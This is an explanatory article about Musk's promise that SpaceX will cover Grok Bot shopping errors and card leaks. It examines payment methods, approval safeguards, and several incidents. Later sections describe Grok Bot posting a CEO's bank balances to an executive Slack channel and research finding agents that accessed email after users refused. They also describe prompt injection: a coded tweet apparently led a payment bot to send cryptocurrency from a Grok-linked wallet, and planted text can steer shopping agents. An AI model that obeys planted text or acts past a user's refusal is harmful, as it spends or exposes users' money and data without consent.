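# Musk's promise that SpaceX will cover Grok Bot's purchase mistakes and card leaks

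## What is Grok Bot, and what did Musk promise?

On October 15, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on the social network X that SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he runs, would compensate users of Grok Bot, its AI agent, if the agent made a mistake with a purchase or leaked their card details. An agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a flight or processing an invoice, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Musk had made a similar promise in August to a user who was thinking of giving Grok Bot access to a bank account.

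Musk made the October promise in reply to an X user who had described booking a flight with Grok Bot. The user said that the airline's website was confusing, that the bot had saved him a lot of time, and that he only had to supply a photograph of his credit card, according to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026). "This works well. If Grok @Bot makes a mistake with a purchase," Musk answered, "or leaks your card (never happened yet), SpaceX will make you whole." Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026) reproduces the post in full. To make someone whole is to restore them to the financial position they would have been in without the loss.

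A few days earlier, Musk himself had recommended that followers who wanted to buy something photograph their credit card and "drop it in the chat". He said the agent would then look for the best deal and place the order. The next day he posted a screenshot of an order for Lego Star Wars kits that he had made this way. *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the order number, Musk's email address and the last four digits of his card were legible. An X user called Enderman then claimed to have tricked Lego's customer service bot into canceling the order, which Musk denied. Musk, not Grok Bot, published those details, so the episode does not contradict his "never happened yet" statement.

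An incident the week before was closer to a card leak. Grok Bot had exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, as Ancell reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (2026). Bank balances are not card numbers, so Musk's claim in parentheses may be true as written, but he offered no evidence for it and outsiders cannot check it.

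### The product

Grok Bot launched on August 11, 2026, as a beta, or test version, open to customers. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it as a team of agents, called Bots, that a user messages from a phone or desktop the way they would text a colleague. Each user's Bots have a computer in the cloud, where they keep working after the user closes the laptop. They are supposed to come back when something needs the user's approval.

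The cloud computer has a web browser, a file system and a terminal for typing commands. A Bot can use another company's ready-made software connection if there is one, and otherwise it uses the ordinary website, reading the screen and filling in the forms. It can therefore buy a ticket from an airline that has no arrangement with SpaceX, although airlines can object. In November, United moved to restrict AI agents from booking its flights, as Campbell reported in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (2026).

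The machine also keeps files and logins from one job to the next, and all of a user's Bots share it. *Introducing Grok Bot*, a launch note from Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX had agreed to buy, therefore advises users to treat any login or file on the machine as available to every Bot they have. A user can also demonstrate a task once and have a Bot repeat it on a schedule.

The launch post focused on office work rather than shopping: updating sales records, processing invoices that arrive by email, and reproducing software bugs. Ten days later, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) gave a longer list of jobs, one of which involved spending money. In that example, a website-building Bot "purchases the domain". By October, Musk was promoting the agent as a general shopper.

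At first, only subscribers to expensive plans could use Grok Bot. These were SuperGrok Heavy at $300 a month, Cursor Ultra at $200, and Cursor Teams Premium at $120 per user (KNTS, *Grok Bot brings always-on AI agents to your Mac and iPhone*). On August 21 the company added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining Cursor Teams plan. It added the SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans on August 26 and a version for large businesses on September 3, according to SpaceXSI's news list (2026).

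Three days before the promise, the company announced a single subscription that combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of X, and said it would be available worldwide within days. *Introducing The X Subscription* (SpaceXSI, 2026) lists paid plans from $8 to $200 a month. Grok Bot does not appear by name in the price table, so it is unclear from the announcement which plan is the cheapest that includes it.

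The latest usage figure for Grok Bot comes from SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, who told analysts on October 20 that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double September's number. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports her saying that businesses were the fastest-growing category. SpaceX did not say how many of the 800,000 let the agent buy things or have given it a card. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had attracted 10 million users since its launch on September 8, but that count is cumulative, not weekly.

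Even a low error rate would produce regular claims at this scale. If one user in 10,000 had a bad purchase each week, there would be 80 cases a week. This rate is only an illustration, since SpaceX hasn't published an error rate.

The agent is also costly to run. On November 1 Musk told a user whose weekly allowance had run out early that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He was talking about the cost of computing power, and any compensation would add to it.

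### SpaceX, xAI, SpaceXAI, SpaceXSI and Cursor

Coverage of Grok Bot uses the names xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI, which belong to the same business at different dates. Musk's AI company, xAI, announced the Grok chatbot in November 2023. SpaceX acquired the company on February 2, 2026. The business then took the name SpaceXAI, for which the US trademark office has an application dated May 6 (USPTO, 2026). It launched Grok Bot under that name in August. By October 12 it was calling itself SpaceXSI, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

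The legal names have changed as well. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) formed a contract between the user and X.AI LLC. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, dated October 12, instead names SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas, and uses "SpaceXSI" as its short name. Two weeks later, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which is most likely the same company after another renaming.

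A consumer who booked a flight on October 15 therefore had a contract with SpaceXAI LLC, but Musk named its parent company, SpaceX, in his reply.

Cursor is a coding tool made by Anysphere, which SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy for $60 billion. Accounts differ on when the purchase closed. In August, KNTS described the deal as still pending, while PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*, written around the release of an earlier Grok model, said SpaceX had already acquired Cursor. The two businesses were already building products together by then. Grok Bot appears to be the first of these, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. Users sign in through Cursor's login system, which is why Cursor subscribers had access from the first day.

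### The August promise

Musk first made such an offer on August 26, about two weeks after the launch. Teslaconomics, a popular X account about Tesla and SpaceX, had written that he was considering connecting Grok Bot to a bank account so it could track his spending, move money, pay bills and flag unusual charges. His partner strongly opposed giving an AI that much access. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User Willing to Give* (2026) quotes Musk's reply: "Try it out. If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole."

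The August wording is broader than the October wording. "Messes up" could cover almost any failure, and the user had just listed bank transfers and bill payments among the jobs he had in mind. In October Musk named only two events, a mistake with a purchase and a leaked card. A transfer to the wrong account would easily fit the August promise, but it would fit the October one only if a transfer counts as a purchase.

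In October, Musk was more specific about who would pay, naming SpaceX. His "we" in August might have meant SpaceX, its AI subsidiary or his companies in general, and Benzinga took it to mean simply "his company".

Teslaconomics had not yet connected his account, and Musk was urging him to do so despite his partner's objection. The man with the flight had already sent his card photo and received his booking, so Musk's reply reassured him after the fact. Other readers could take it as encouragement to do the same.

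Neither post contains a maximum amount, a deadline or a way to make a claim. They also don't cover what proof a user would need, or what happens if the user's own instructions were partly to blame. Benzinga noted that the product's documentation recommends requiring approval for purchases and financial transfers. Musk did not limit his offer to users who followed that advice.

### What SpaceX has said since

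SpaceX has not publicly confirmed either promise. RedUSERS reported that by October 15 the company had received a press inquiry about Musk's statement but had not confirmed it, and that Musk had been vague about how any compensation would work. Benzinga's story on the August promise includes no comment from the company.

Jornal 24 Horas, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, found no such policy in Grok's terms of use and no report of anyone having received compensation. It also noted that Musk had not explained whether there would be limits, or whether SpaceX would replace money stolen using leaked card data. The same article opens by saying that purchase errors will turn into refunds "immediately", but Musk's post gave no timetable, and the written terms make users responsible for the agent's actions.

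In the seven weeks between the August promise and October 14, SpaceXSI added posts to its news list about new plans, new models and business uses of Grok Bot, but none about a purchase guarantee. Musk and Shotwell both discussed the product on the October 20 earnings call, five days after the second promise. Osmonbekov's account of the call covers growth, costs and computing capacity, and mentions no guarantee. SpaceX did not answer Osmonbekov's request for comment, but that article was about costs, so the lack of a reply is only weak evidence about the promise.

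As of early December 2026, users have only the text of two replies on X to rely on. SpaceX is not known to have confirmed the promise, attached conditions to it or told users where to send a claim, and Musk is not known to have retracted it.

### How a card payment works

Whether a user needs SpaceX to cover a loss depends partly on how much the card system would refund anyway. A card purchase usually involves five parties. To buy a $400 plane ticket, the cardholder, or an agent with the cardholder's number, enters the card details on the airline's website. The airline, which is the merchant, passes the details to its bank, and that bank asks the card issuer for approval through the card network. The issuer is the bank or company that gave the cardholder the card and sends the monthly bill. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules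 they must follow.

If the issuer approves, the airline can confirm the booking within seconds. Typically over the next few days, the issuer pays the airline's bank through the network, the bank credits the airline after deducting fees, and the issuer adds $400 to the cardholder's bill. The card number remains valid for further purchases, unlike a single-use card number, which works for only one approved purchase.

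A chargeback reverses the payment. The cardholder disputes the $400 with the issuer, which may credit the amount provisionally while it investigates. If the dispute fits one of the grounds in the network's rules, the issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which usually takes it from the airline. The airline can contest this with evidence, such as a record that it delivered exactly the ticket the customer's agent ordered. If the airline wins, the charge goes back on the cardholder's bill.

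When Grok Bot types a customer's card number into an airline's checkout page, SpaceX is not one of the five parties to the payment. It never handles the $400 and cannot order a chargeback, so to keep Musk's promise it would have to pay the user out of its own funds. A user who had already recovered the full $400 through the card issuer would have little or nothing left to claim, so the promise matters most for losses that the issuer refuses to refund.

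## Which losses would the promise cover?

If a card issuer refuses a refund, the user would have to show that the loss is covered by one sentence Musk posted on X. SpaceX is not known to have defined any of the sentence's terms, so the best guides to what it covers are the ordinary meaning of its words, the context of the post, and the conditions other companies attach to similar promises.

### "A mistake with a purchase"

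The clearest kind of mistake is a purchase that departs from the user's instructions, as when a user asks for a flight on March 12 and Grok Bot books one on March 21, or asks for one pair of shoes and gets two. American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, which describes a planned protection against errors by AI shopping agents, defines an error as a purchase that deviates from what the cardholder approved beforehand.

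A bad purchase that still follows the user's instructions is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Denver, and Grok Bot picks one with an 11-hour layover when a direct flight costs $5 more. The agent has done what the user asked, but most people would say a human assistant who booked that flight had made a mistake. Musk had told followers the agent would look for the best deal, so a user could reasonably expect his promise to cover a plainly bad one.

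Musk promised to pay if Grok Bot made a mistake, which gives little support for covering every result a user regrets. If a user gets what he asked for and then changes his mind, Grok Bot hasn't made a mistake. American Express warns that it may refuse claims where the request used subjective terms, such as "best" or "really nice". By that standard, a request for the best deal might also be too subjective.

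Many disputes would depend on what the user asked for. If a user asks on a Wednesday for a ticket for "next Friday", that can mean a date two or nine days away, and the user and the company could each blame the other if Grok Bot buys the wrong one. Musat, writing for the payments news site The Paypers, noted that questions remain about how to tell a user's intent from an agent's error in carrying it out.

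It is also unclear whether the words "with a purchase" cover losses when the agent fails to buy anything. If Grok Bot stalls at the checkout while a fare rises from $400 to $550, the user loses $150, but a strict reading would exclude this loss because no purchase took place. An unrequested order fits the wording more easily because the agent bought something it should not have.

### "Leaks your card"

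If Grok Bot posted a card number in a group chat or sent it to a stranger, that would clearly be a leak. RedUSERS reported that the bot exposed the chief executive's bank balances by confusing two Slack channels with similar names, and it could misdirect a card number the same way.

An intruder could also copy a card number stored on Grok Bot's cloud computer, without any action by the agent. The more natural reading of "leaks" includes this theft, because people commonly call a break-in at a company a data leak, and the computer is part of what the customer pays for. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* includes the cloud computer in its description of how Grok Bot is built. A narrower reading would cover only numbers that Grok Bot itself disclosed.

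If Grok Bot enters the card number correctly on an airline's website and criminals steal it from the airline's systems six months later, Musk's promise doesn't cover the loss, because the airline leaked the number.

It is also unclear which agents count as Grok Bot. Users can add Bots that other users have made, and SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* disclaim responsibility for what those Bots do and for any data they access. SpaceX could argue that the promise does not cover a shopping Bot made by another user. However, Musk made no such exception, and a customer might not see a shared Bot as a separate product.

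### "Make you whole"

Making a user whole may take less than the full purchase price. For example, a user might tell Grok Bot to buy a toaster from a shop that charges $70, and it might buy the same toaster elsewhere for $90. If he keeps the toaster, he has lost $20.

Intuit applies the same logic to its tax software. TurboTax's *How do I submit a claim* explains that the company reimburses penalties and interest under its guarantee of accurate calculations. The customer remains responsible for the tax itself, which they would have owed even if the software had worked.

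The user's loss may also exceed the purchase price. A foreign purchase can incur a currency fee, and a wrong flight can waste a prepaid hotel night. American Express plans to cover the full transaction and "other reasonable charges directly incurred" because of the agent's error. Return postage would probably qualify. The hotel night is less certain to qualify, since the user booked it separately and would have paid for it anyway.

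Musk's phrase covers more than that. Without the error, the user would have slept in the hotel, so a payment that leaves out the wasted night does not make him whole. By the same reasoning, he could ask for compensation for the three hours he spent on the phone to the airline, but there is no bill for those hours, and he and SpaceX could easily disagree about their value. A refund of the price is the narrowest reading of the phrase, and Musk could have written "refund" if that was all he meant.

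### Who is "you"?

Musk's post reads as a promise to more people than the one man he was answering, though SpaceX could argue that it covers that man alone. The man's booking had already succeeded, and Musk wrote in general terms about what would happen if the agent made a mistake. Jornal 24 Horas describes the man as a user whose post Musk had republished, which would have shown the exchange to Musk's own followers.

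Most readers would take "you" to mean anyone who uses Grok Bot. That includes at least the 800,000 paid weekly users whom Osmonbekov reported.

The person who uses Grok Bot may not be the person who loses money. An employee might give it a company card, or a husband might give it a photo of his wife's. Taken literally, "your card" covers neither card, although the employer or the wife would bear the loss. The employer's case matters more because business use is growing fast.

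### What Musk left out

Without a cap, the promise would require SpaceX to pay $2,000 to a user who had that amount stolen and $40,000 to a business whose agent spent that much on the wrong machine. If SpaceX later announced a $500 limit per claim, each would receive $500.

Whether a user receives anything could depend on the deadline for claims. TurboTax customers must submit a claim within 30 days of the date on their first penalty notice. A traveler who books in October for March might not notice a wrong date for five months. A 30-day limit would rule out his claim if it ran from the purchase, but not if it ran from the discovery. Musk also did not say whether the promise covers purchases made before October 15, or how long the offer will last.

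The user would also need some proof. TurboTax asks for a complete copy of the official notice, which neither the customer nor the company wrote. For a wrong ticket, the closest equivalent is the user's message to Grok Bot together with the airline's confirmation. SpaceXAI's product document *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises users to keep an action log for important decisions, which would also help. It is much harder to prove that a thief got a card number from Grok Bot, because the user might have given the same number to 20 shops. If SpaceX insisted on certainty, few such claims would succeed.

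Because there is no claims procedure, users don't know whether to send a claim to SpaceX, its subsidiary SpaceXSI or Musk. They also don't know who would decide the claim or whether they could appeal. If SpaceX judges its own agent's mistakes, it can choose the narrow reading of the promise every time.

Musk excluded no countries, whereas American Express limits its planned protection to credit cards that two of its companies issue in the United States. Musk posted to a worldwide audience, and news outlets repeated his offer in Portuguese and Spanish, so a customer in São Paulo could fairly assume that it applied to him. A later restriction to US users would leave him with no claim.

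Musk did not say whether a user must first try the merchant or the card issuer. American Express requires the cardholder to start a return where possible before filing a claim. If SpaceX imposed a similar rule, a user might wait weeks for the merchant's answer, and SpaceX would pay only the remaining loss. Without any rule, a user might go to SpaceX first and miss the card issuer's deadline while waiting for a reply.

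The last gap concerns mistakes that the user approved. SpaceXAI tells users to check the details of an action before they approve it. If a user approves a booking with the wrong date, SpaceX might hold him responsible. He could answer that Grok Bot made the mistake and he only failed to catch it.

The card photo is a more awkward example. By November 23, SpaceXAI had headed part of the same page "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". If SpaceX paid only people who followed that advice, it would exclude those who had done what Musk recommended, including the man he was answering.

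### Four invented cases

The following cases and their figures are invented. In each, the airline, the shop and the card issuer refund nothing, and the figures leave out the value of lost time. On the narrow reading, SpaceX pays only if Grok Bot did not follow a clear instruction or itself disclosed the card details, and it refunds only the purchase price or the stolen sum. The broad reading also covers bad choices, results the user regrets, theft of card details from the cloud computer, and knock-on costs.

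| Invented case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| A $600 nonrefundable ticket for the wrong date | $600 | $850 |
| A $250 order from a fake store that never arrives | $0 | $250 |
| A card copied from the cloud computer, on which a thief spends $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| A vague request that yields an $80 item the user dislikes | $0 | $80 |
| Total | $600 | $3,180 |

The most natural reading is close to the broad one. Under it, SpaceX would pay the same amounts as under the broad reading in the first three cases, $3,100 in total, and nothing in the fourth.

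In the ticket case, the user asks for March 12 and Grok Bot books March 21. He finds out at the airport, pays $700 for a seat the next morning and loses a $150 hotel night. He would have spent the original $600 on flights anyway, so the mistake costs him $850. A refund of that $600 would leave him $250 short.

The buyer in the fake-store case asked for a particular pair of headphones at the lowest price. A careful shopper checks whether a store is real, so choosing a fake one is a mistake with a purchase in any ordinary sense. On the narrow reading, SpaceX would still owe nothing, because Grok Bot followed the instruction and the seller committed the fraud. The buyer then gets the headphones from a real shop for $300, but his loss is still $250 because he would have had to pay the $300 anyway. The fake store also has his card number, which Grok Bot typed into the checkout page. If the criminals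 use the card again, he could claim those charges as the result of a leak.

Whether the promise covers the $2,000 theft depends almost entirely on how the thief got the card number. In this case an intruder copied it from the cloud computer, so SpaceX would owe nothing under the narrow reading. If Grok Bot had posted the number in a public channel, SpaceX would owe $2,000 under either reading.

In the last case, the user asked for "something nice for the kitchen" and received an $80 fruit bowl that he finds ugly. He could recover the $80 only if a mistake means any result he regrets. He would also have to give up the bowl, because keeping it along with the refund would leave him better off than before. If he had asked for a blue bowl and Grok Bot had bought a red one, SpaceX would owe him $80 even on the narrow reading.

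## How can Grok Bot buy the wrong thing or expose a card?

Grok Bot can buy the wrong thing if it misreads the request, picks the wrong option on a website, places an order twice, or follows instructions that an outsider has planted. It can expose a card number only if the number reaches the agent, its chats or its cloud computer, so the risk depends heavily on how the user pays. Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, gives the agent a card number that works once. If the user instead sends a photo of the card, the agent receives the real number, which works until the card expires or the issuer replaces it.

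### How a purchase goes wrong

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still get many orders wrong, because each order takes many steps. To book a flight, it has to set the dates, choose a fare, enter the passenger's name, decline the extras and submit the payment page. Suppose, for illustration, that an order takes 20 steps and Grok Bot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, only about 82% of orders will be free of errors.

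Outdated memory can cause errors before the agent opens a website. A Bot keeps its user's preferences and summaries of past work, and if it remembers an old address, it could send the right item there. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises users to correct outdated assumptions and have the Bot check current data before important decisions.

Duplicate orders are another risk. Cursor warns that Bots working on the same job in parallel can repeat each other's work, so two Bots asked to restock an office might each buy the printer paper. Scheduled jobs, which Cursor calls routines, have a test button, but a test run does real work, so testing a weekly grocery order could actually buy the groceries. The user can tell a Bot to stop at any time, but that does not undo what it has already done.

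The main safeguard is Auto Review, in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they run. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, this model can let an action proceed, block it, or send it to the user, who sees the details and can allow or deny it. If a routine needs approval while the user is away, the request expires after about 30 minutes and the action does not run.

Grok Bot may make a purchase without asking the user first. Whether it asks depends on the tool, the risk of the action and the user's rules, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*. A user who wants to check every order has to add an "Ask first" rule for purchases, as the company suggests. The rule always stops a matching action until the user responds.

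Approval also comes too late for anything the agent has already bought. If Grok Bot books a nonrefundable hotel and then asks for approval to book the flight, the user can refuse the flight but still has to pay for the hotel.

### Paying through Link

Link lists Grok Bot among the agents that can use its wallet. After the user connects the wallet once, Grok Bot can request payments from the cards and bank accounts stored there.

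Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* sets out the procedure for developers. For a $400 plane ticket bought through an ordinary card form, it works as follows:

1. Grok Bot finds the ticket and sends Link a spend request. The request gives the amount, the airline's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters.
2. The user reads the request on Link's website or in its app and has 30 minutes to approve or decline it.
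3. If the user approves, Link creates a single-use card number for the purchase.
4. Grok Bot enters that number on the airline's payment page, and Link charges the user's stored card or bank account.

The real card number stays with Link. Grok Bot and the airline receive only the temporary one, which in Stripe's example expires 12 hours after the request. On some checkout pages that Stripe runs, the agent can use a payment token instead of handling any card number.

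If taxes raise the fare to $430, Grok Bot has to ask the user to approve the new total. Because the single-use number can't be charged twice, it also prevents one kind of duplicate order, where the airline's page freezes after taking the payment and Grok Bot submits the form again.

Stripe recommends that agents running on remote servers save even a temporary card number to a file rather than display it, because displayed numbers can remain in chat records and logs. But a thief who found the number after the purchase could not use it.

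Link is much less effective against a wrong choice within the approved amount. The user approves a description that the agent wrote, and the itemized list is optional. If Grok Bot writes "March 12" in the request but selects March 21 on the airline's website at the same price, the payment goes through. Link therefore might not have prevented the wrong-date ticket in the invented cases above.

It would help more with the fake store. The user would see the store's name and web address before paying, and might realize the store was fake. If he approved the purchase anyway, he would lose the $250, but the card number the criminals got would no longer work.

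Users can also give up some of this control. Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that users had to review every request when Stripe launched the wallet, but that the company planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. Link now lets users approve either each purchase or a budget. With an approved budget of $500, an agent could make several bad purchases before it had to ask again.

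Only customers in the United States and Canada can use Link's agent payments, although the sellers can be elsewhere. The customer in São Paulo who read Musk's promise in Portuguese could not pay this way.

### Sending a photo of the card

A user can attach a photo of their card to the chat and tell Grok Bot what to buy. This requires no wallet and works on any website that accepts the card. Many cards have the security code on the back, so the user may need to attach two photos.

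Before the agent reaches the airline's website, the app sends the request containing the card number to Cursor's servers. They pass the prompt to the company whose AI model will handle it, which may be SpaceXSI or an outside provider. According to SpaceXSI, the providers do not keep prompts under Cursor's agreements, but they may store data that their abuse or safety filters flag.

Grok Bot then reads the digits from the photo and types them into the payment page. The airline receives the real number, as it would if the customer had typed it.

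After the purchase, the photo remains in the conversation. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* says conversations are stored outside the cloud computer, so deleting the computer's files or resetting it does not remove them. Cursor offers a search tool that can find earlier messages and files across all of a user's Bots.

Grok Bot may also have saved the image to the cloud computer while working, where every Bot the user has could open it. The computer's browser may have stored the card details to fill in later forms. Deleting the Bot removes its conversation but leaves the computer's files and browser sessions in place, so a user who wanted to remove every copy would have to check the files and browser too.

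Approval is also weaker than with Link. A single-use number has a fixed amount, but a real card works at any merchant up to its credit limit. A user who sends a photo of a card to buy a $400 ticket has given Grok Bot the means to buy a $4,000 one. Auto Review might stop the larger purchase, and an "Ask first" rule would. The card issuer might also ask for verification, in which case Grok Bot is supposed to hand control to the user.

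### Saved cards and secure forms

Users who don't want Link have alternatives to a card photo. As of November 12, SpaceXSI listed these payment options: a card saved in Vault, a card entered in a Secure Form, and three connected wallets (Link, X Money and Shop Pay). It did not list a card photo. SpaceXSI may have added some of these options after Musk made his promise.

The user types the card details into a Secure Form that appears in the chat. The software enters them on the payment page without sending them to the AI model. This takes a little more effort than sending a photo of the card, but it keeps the number out of the conversation.

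Vault stores logins and cards, and SpaceXSI gives two different accounts of how Vault handles cards. *Grok Bot security FAQ* says that saved cards are filled in without the model seeing them. *Grok Bot security* describes an exception for chats in the Grok Bot app, where the Bot can see a saved card's number and security code so that it can type them at checkout. The second account is probably accurate, since it describes a specific exception and gives a reason for it, while the FAQ is a short summary.

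Grok Bot can also use a card saved in Vault without getting approval for each payment. SpaceXSI advises people not to save their card there if they want to approve every payment.

| Way to pay | Can Grok Bot read the real card number? | Does the user approve each payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Link single-use card | No | Yes, unless the user has approved a budget |
| Card photo in the chat | Yes | Only if Auto Review or the user's own rule requires it |
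| Card saved in Vault | Probably, in chats in the app | Not by default |
| Card entered in a Secure Form | No | The user has to enter the card details |

The company's advice about chats has also varied. In one version of its page on approvals and security, SpaceXAI warns users not to send passwords or one-time codes in ordinary chat, but does not mention card numbers. By November 23, the page's heading also covered payment details. A customer who had read only the narrower warning could reasonably have thought that sending a photo of a card was acceptable.

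### One computer for all of a user's Bots

One Grok Bot customer should not be able to open another's card photo, since each user has a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own memory and operating system. The user's own Bots pose a greater risk because they share one machine.

Each Bot has its own screen on that machine, but SpaceXSI warns that the screens are not security boundaries. A Bot that writes reports for colleagues could therefore open household bills that another Bot had saved on the machine. The Bots' conversations are separate, though one Bot can pass information or images to another.

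Where a mistake can end up depends on which accounts the user has connected. Grok Bot's Slack connection posts under the user's name in any channel where that user can post, so it can send private information to a whole company without special access.

A card number could also leak through a demonstration. When a user demonstrates a task, the software records the screen for up to ten minutes, and the Bot turns the recording into reusable instructions, called a skill. Cursor tells users to keep secrets out of these recordings. If someone typed a card number during the demonstration and it ended up in the skill, sharing the Bot by public link could expose the number, because the link includes the Bot's skills.

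Large businesses get more protection than individuals. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can restrict which websites the cloud computer may contact or record what their Bots do, and both controls are off by default. An individual who needs to show how a card number leaked would have to rely mainly on the chat, which displays the Bot's activity alongside its messages.

### The Slack disclosure

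Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, had connected Grok Bot to his bank account, and it exposed his balances in Slack. In early October he wrote on X that the agent had posted under his name.

*Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the screenshots that Mac published. The Bot had posted a "monthly financial audit" to a channel for the company's executives. The audit included his checking account and the cost of building a home gym in a barn, including the septic tank drains. When Mac confronted the Bot, it replied "That's on me" and offered to delete the post if it was still there.

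Accounts of the cause differ. RedUSERS blamed a mix-up between two Slack channels, while Ancell linked the disclosure to the cloud computer that Mac's agents shared. Both could be right, since the shared computer could explain how a Bot that posted to Slack had access to the bank data, and the channels' similar names why it chose that one. The Bot's apology doesn't settle this, because an AI model can produce a plausible apology that is wrong about the cause.

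An "Ask first" rule for Slack messages should have shown Mac the text and its destination before the Bot posted it. He would still have had to notice that the channel was wrong, which is easy to miss when two channels have similar names.

The audit listed "card paydowns", or payments toward card debt, but Tangermann's account does not mention a card number, so this was not the kind of leak Musk named in October. It fits Musk's August promise better, because the agent had plainly messed up. However, it is hard to say what payment would fully compensate someone whose colleagues have read his bank balances.

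### Musk's Lego order

For his own demonstration, Musk asked for Lego sets suitable for young children, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES* (2026). The order came to $241.34.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026) reported that the screenshots Musk posted to his more than 240 million followers showed addresses and the last four digits of his card. Musk said the address was one his security team used, not his home, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026).

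The last four digits of a card are not enough to make an online payment. They can still help someone impersonate a customer, because some companies ask for them, along with an order number or email address, to verify callers. If an ordinary user published a similar screenshot and lost money as a result, Musk's promise would probably not apply, because the user, not Grok Bot, would have disclosed the information.

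### "Never happened yet"

Neither incident disproves Musk's statement that it has "never happened yet". He also put those words directly after mentioning a card leak, so he did not claim that Grok Bot had never made a purchase mistake.

It also covered a short period, since the product had been available for 65 days when Musk wrote the post. Stolen card numbers can go unused for months, and a customer who then finds a strange charge usually can't tell which company lost the number. At most, Musk could have known that SpaceX had not detected a leak and that no user had traced one to Grok Bot.

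Two reports in November raised wider questions about the company's security. Dent (2026) wrote in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* that a flaw in Grok Build, an AI agent for writing software, let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI itself. Grok Build is a separate product, so the leak does not contradict Musk's claim about Grok Bot.

The second report, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), published on the Israeli news site Ynet, covered three studies of security and privacy failures in Grok. The researchers found a flaw that let attackers take over servers, and tens of thousands of apps that exposed sensitive information. They also found AI agents that tried to access users' email and calendars after the users had refused.

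That last finding matters most for purchases, because approval protects a user only if the agent accepts a refusal. SpaceXSI says Grok Bot does not retry a denied action until the user sends another message. קאהאן's summary describes failures by Grok generally, so it is not clear evidence that Grok Bot breaks this rule.

### Prompt injection

An outsider can also cause a bad purchase deliberately. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in a web page or message that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction. Shopping agents are vulnerable because they have to read text written by strangers, including product descriptions and customer reviews. Planted text might steer the agent toward a particular product or cause it to enter the user's details on the wrong website.

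An incident in May 2026 showed that such an attack can move money without stealing any credentials. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how someone tagged the Grok chatbot in a coded public post on X. Bankrbot, an automated payment service, then sent 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, apparently acting on Grok's public reply. The attacker never obtained the wallet's private key, the secret code that controls its funds.

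This happened three months before Grok Bot launched and involved a different product, so it is weak evidence of how easily Grok Bot can be fooled. But it shows that hiding a card number is not enough, because an agent that is allowed to spend can lose its user's money even if the attacker never learns the number.

SpaceXSI has described one defense, for the email address that users can give their Bots. Grok Bot marks each message as coming from the user or from someone else, and instructions inside an email do not count as the user's permission to send anything or act. The rule is sensible, but Grok Bot still has to apply it correctly to messages written to deceive it.

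If a defense fails, the damage depends on the payment method. If Grok Bot has a card photo, a successful attack could expose the real number, and the thief could use it elsewhere until the issuer blocked the card. With Link, the attacker would normally need the user to approve a request, and would get at most one payment of the approved amount. A budget removes some of that protection, because the user may not see each request.

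Approval does not fully prevent these problems either, because the agent fills in the spend request, and a deceived agent may describe the purchase misleadingly. The agent also supplies the seller's name for ordinary card forms. If it pays with a token, Link identifies the seller instead, which makes the seller's name harder to falsify.

### How often does it go wrong?

Test results for one AI model would not give Grok Bot's error rate. SpaceXSI says Grok Bot selects a model for each task, either SpaceXSI's own or another company's, and does not show the user which one it used. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a customer cannot choose one or confirm that Grok Bot used one for a purchase.

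The two purchases Musk publicized, the flight and the Lego sets, both appear to have succeeded, but that is very weak evidence of reliability. An agent that got one order in ten wrong would still get two in a row right 81% of the time, and people promoting a product tend to publicize its successes.

SpaceX could produce much better evidence by checking a random sample of orders against what users asked for. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, it would need a sample of about 3,000 purchases with no errors. With hundreds of thousands of weekly users, it may well have enough orders.

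Prompt injection is harder to measure because attackers adapt. An agent that resists every attack in a test may still fail against one written afterward, so a low failure rate applies only to the attacks the testers tried. Card leaks are even harder to measure because a leak doesn't show up on the cardholder's bill until someone uses the number.

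## What do the written terms say about losses?

SpaceXSI's written terms contain nothing like Musk's promise. They make the user responsible for what Grok Bot buys, and largely for what happens if someone steals a card number from the company's systems. The main exceptions are for gross negligence and willful misconduct. But two California judges ruled in 2026 that Grok users had never agreed to the terms, because the sign-up page did not display them clearly enough.

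### Which documents apply

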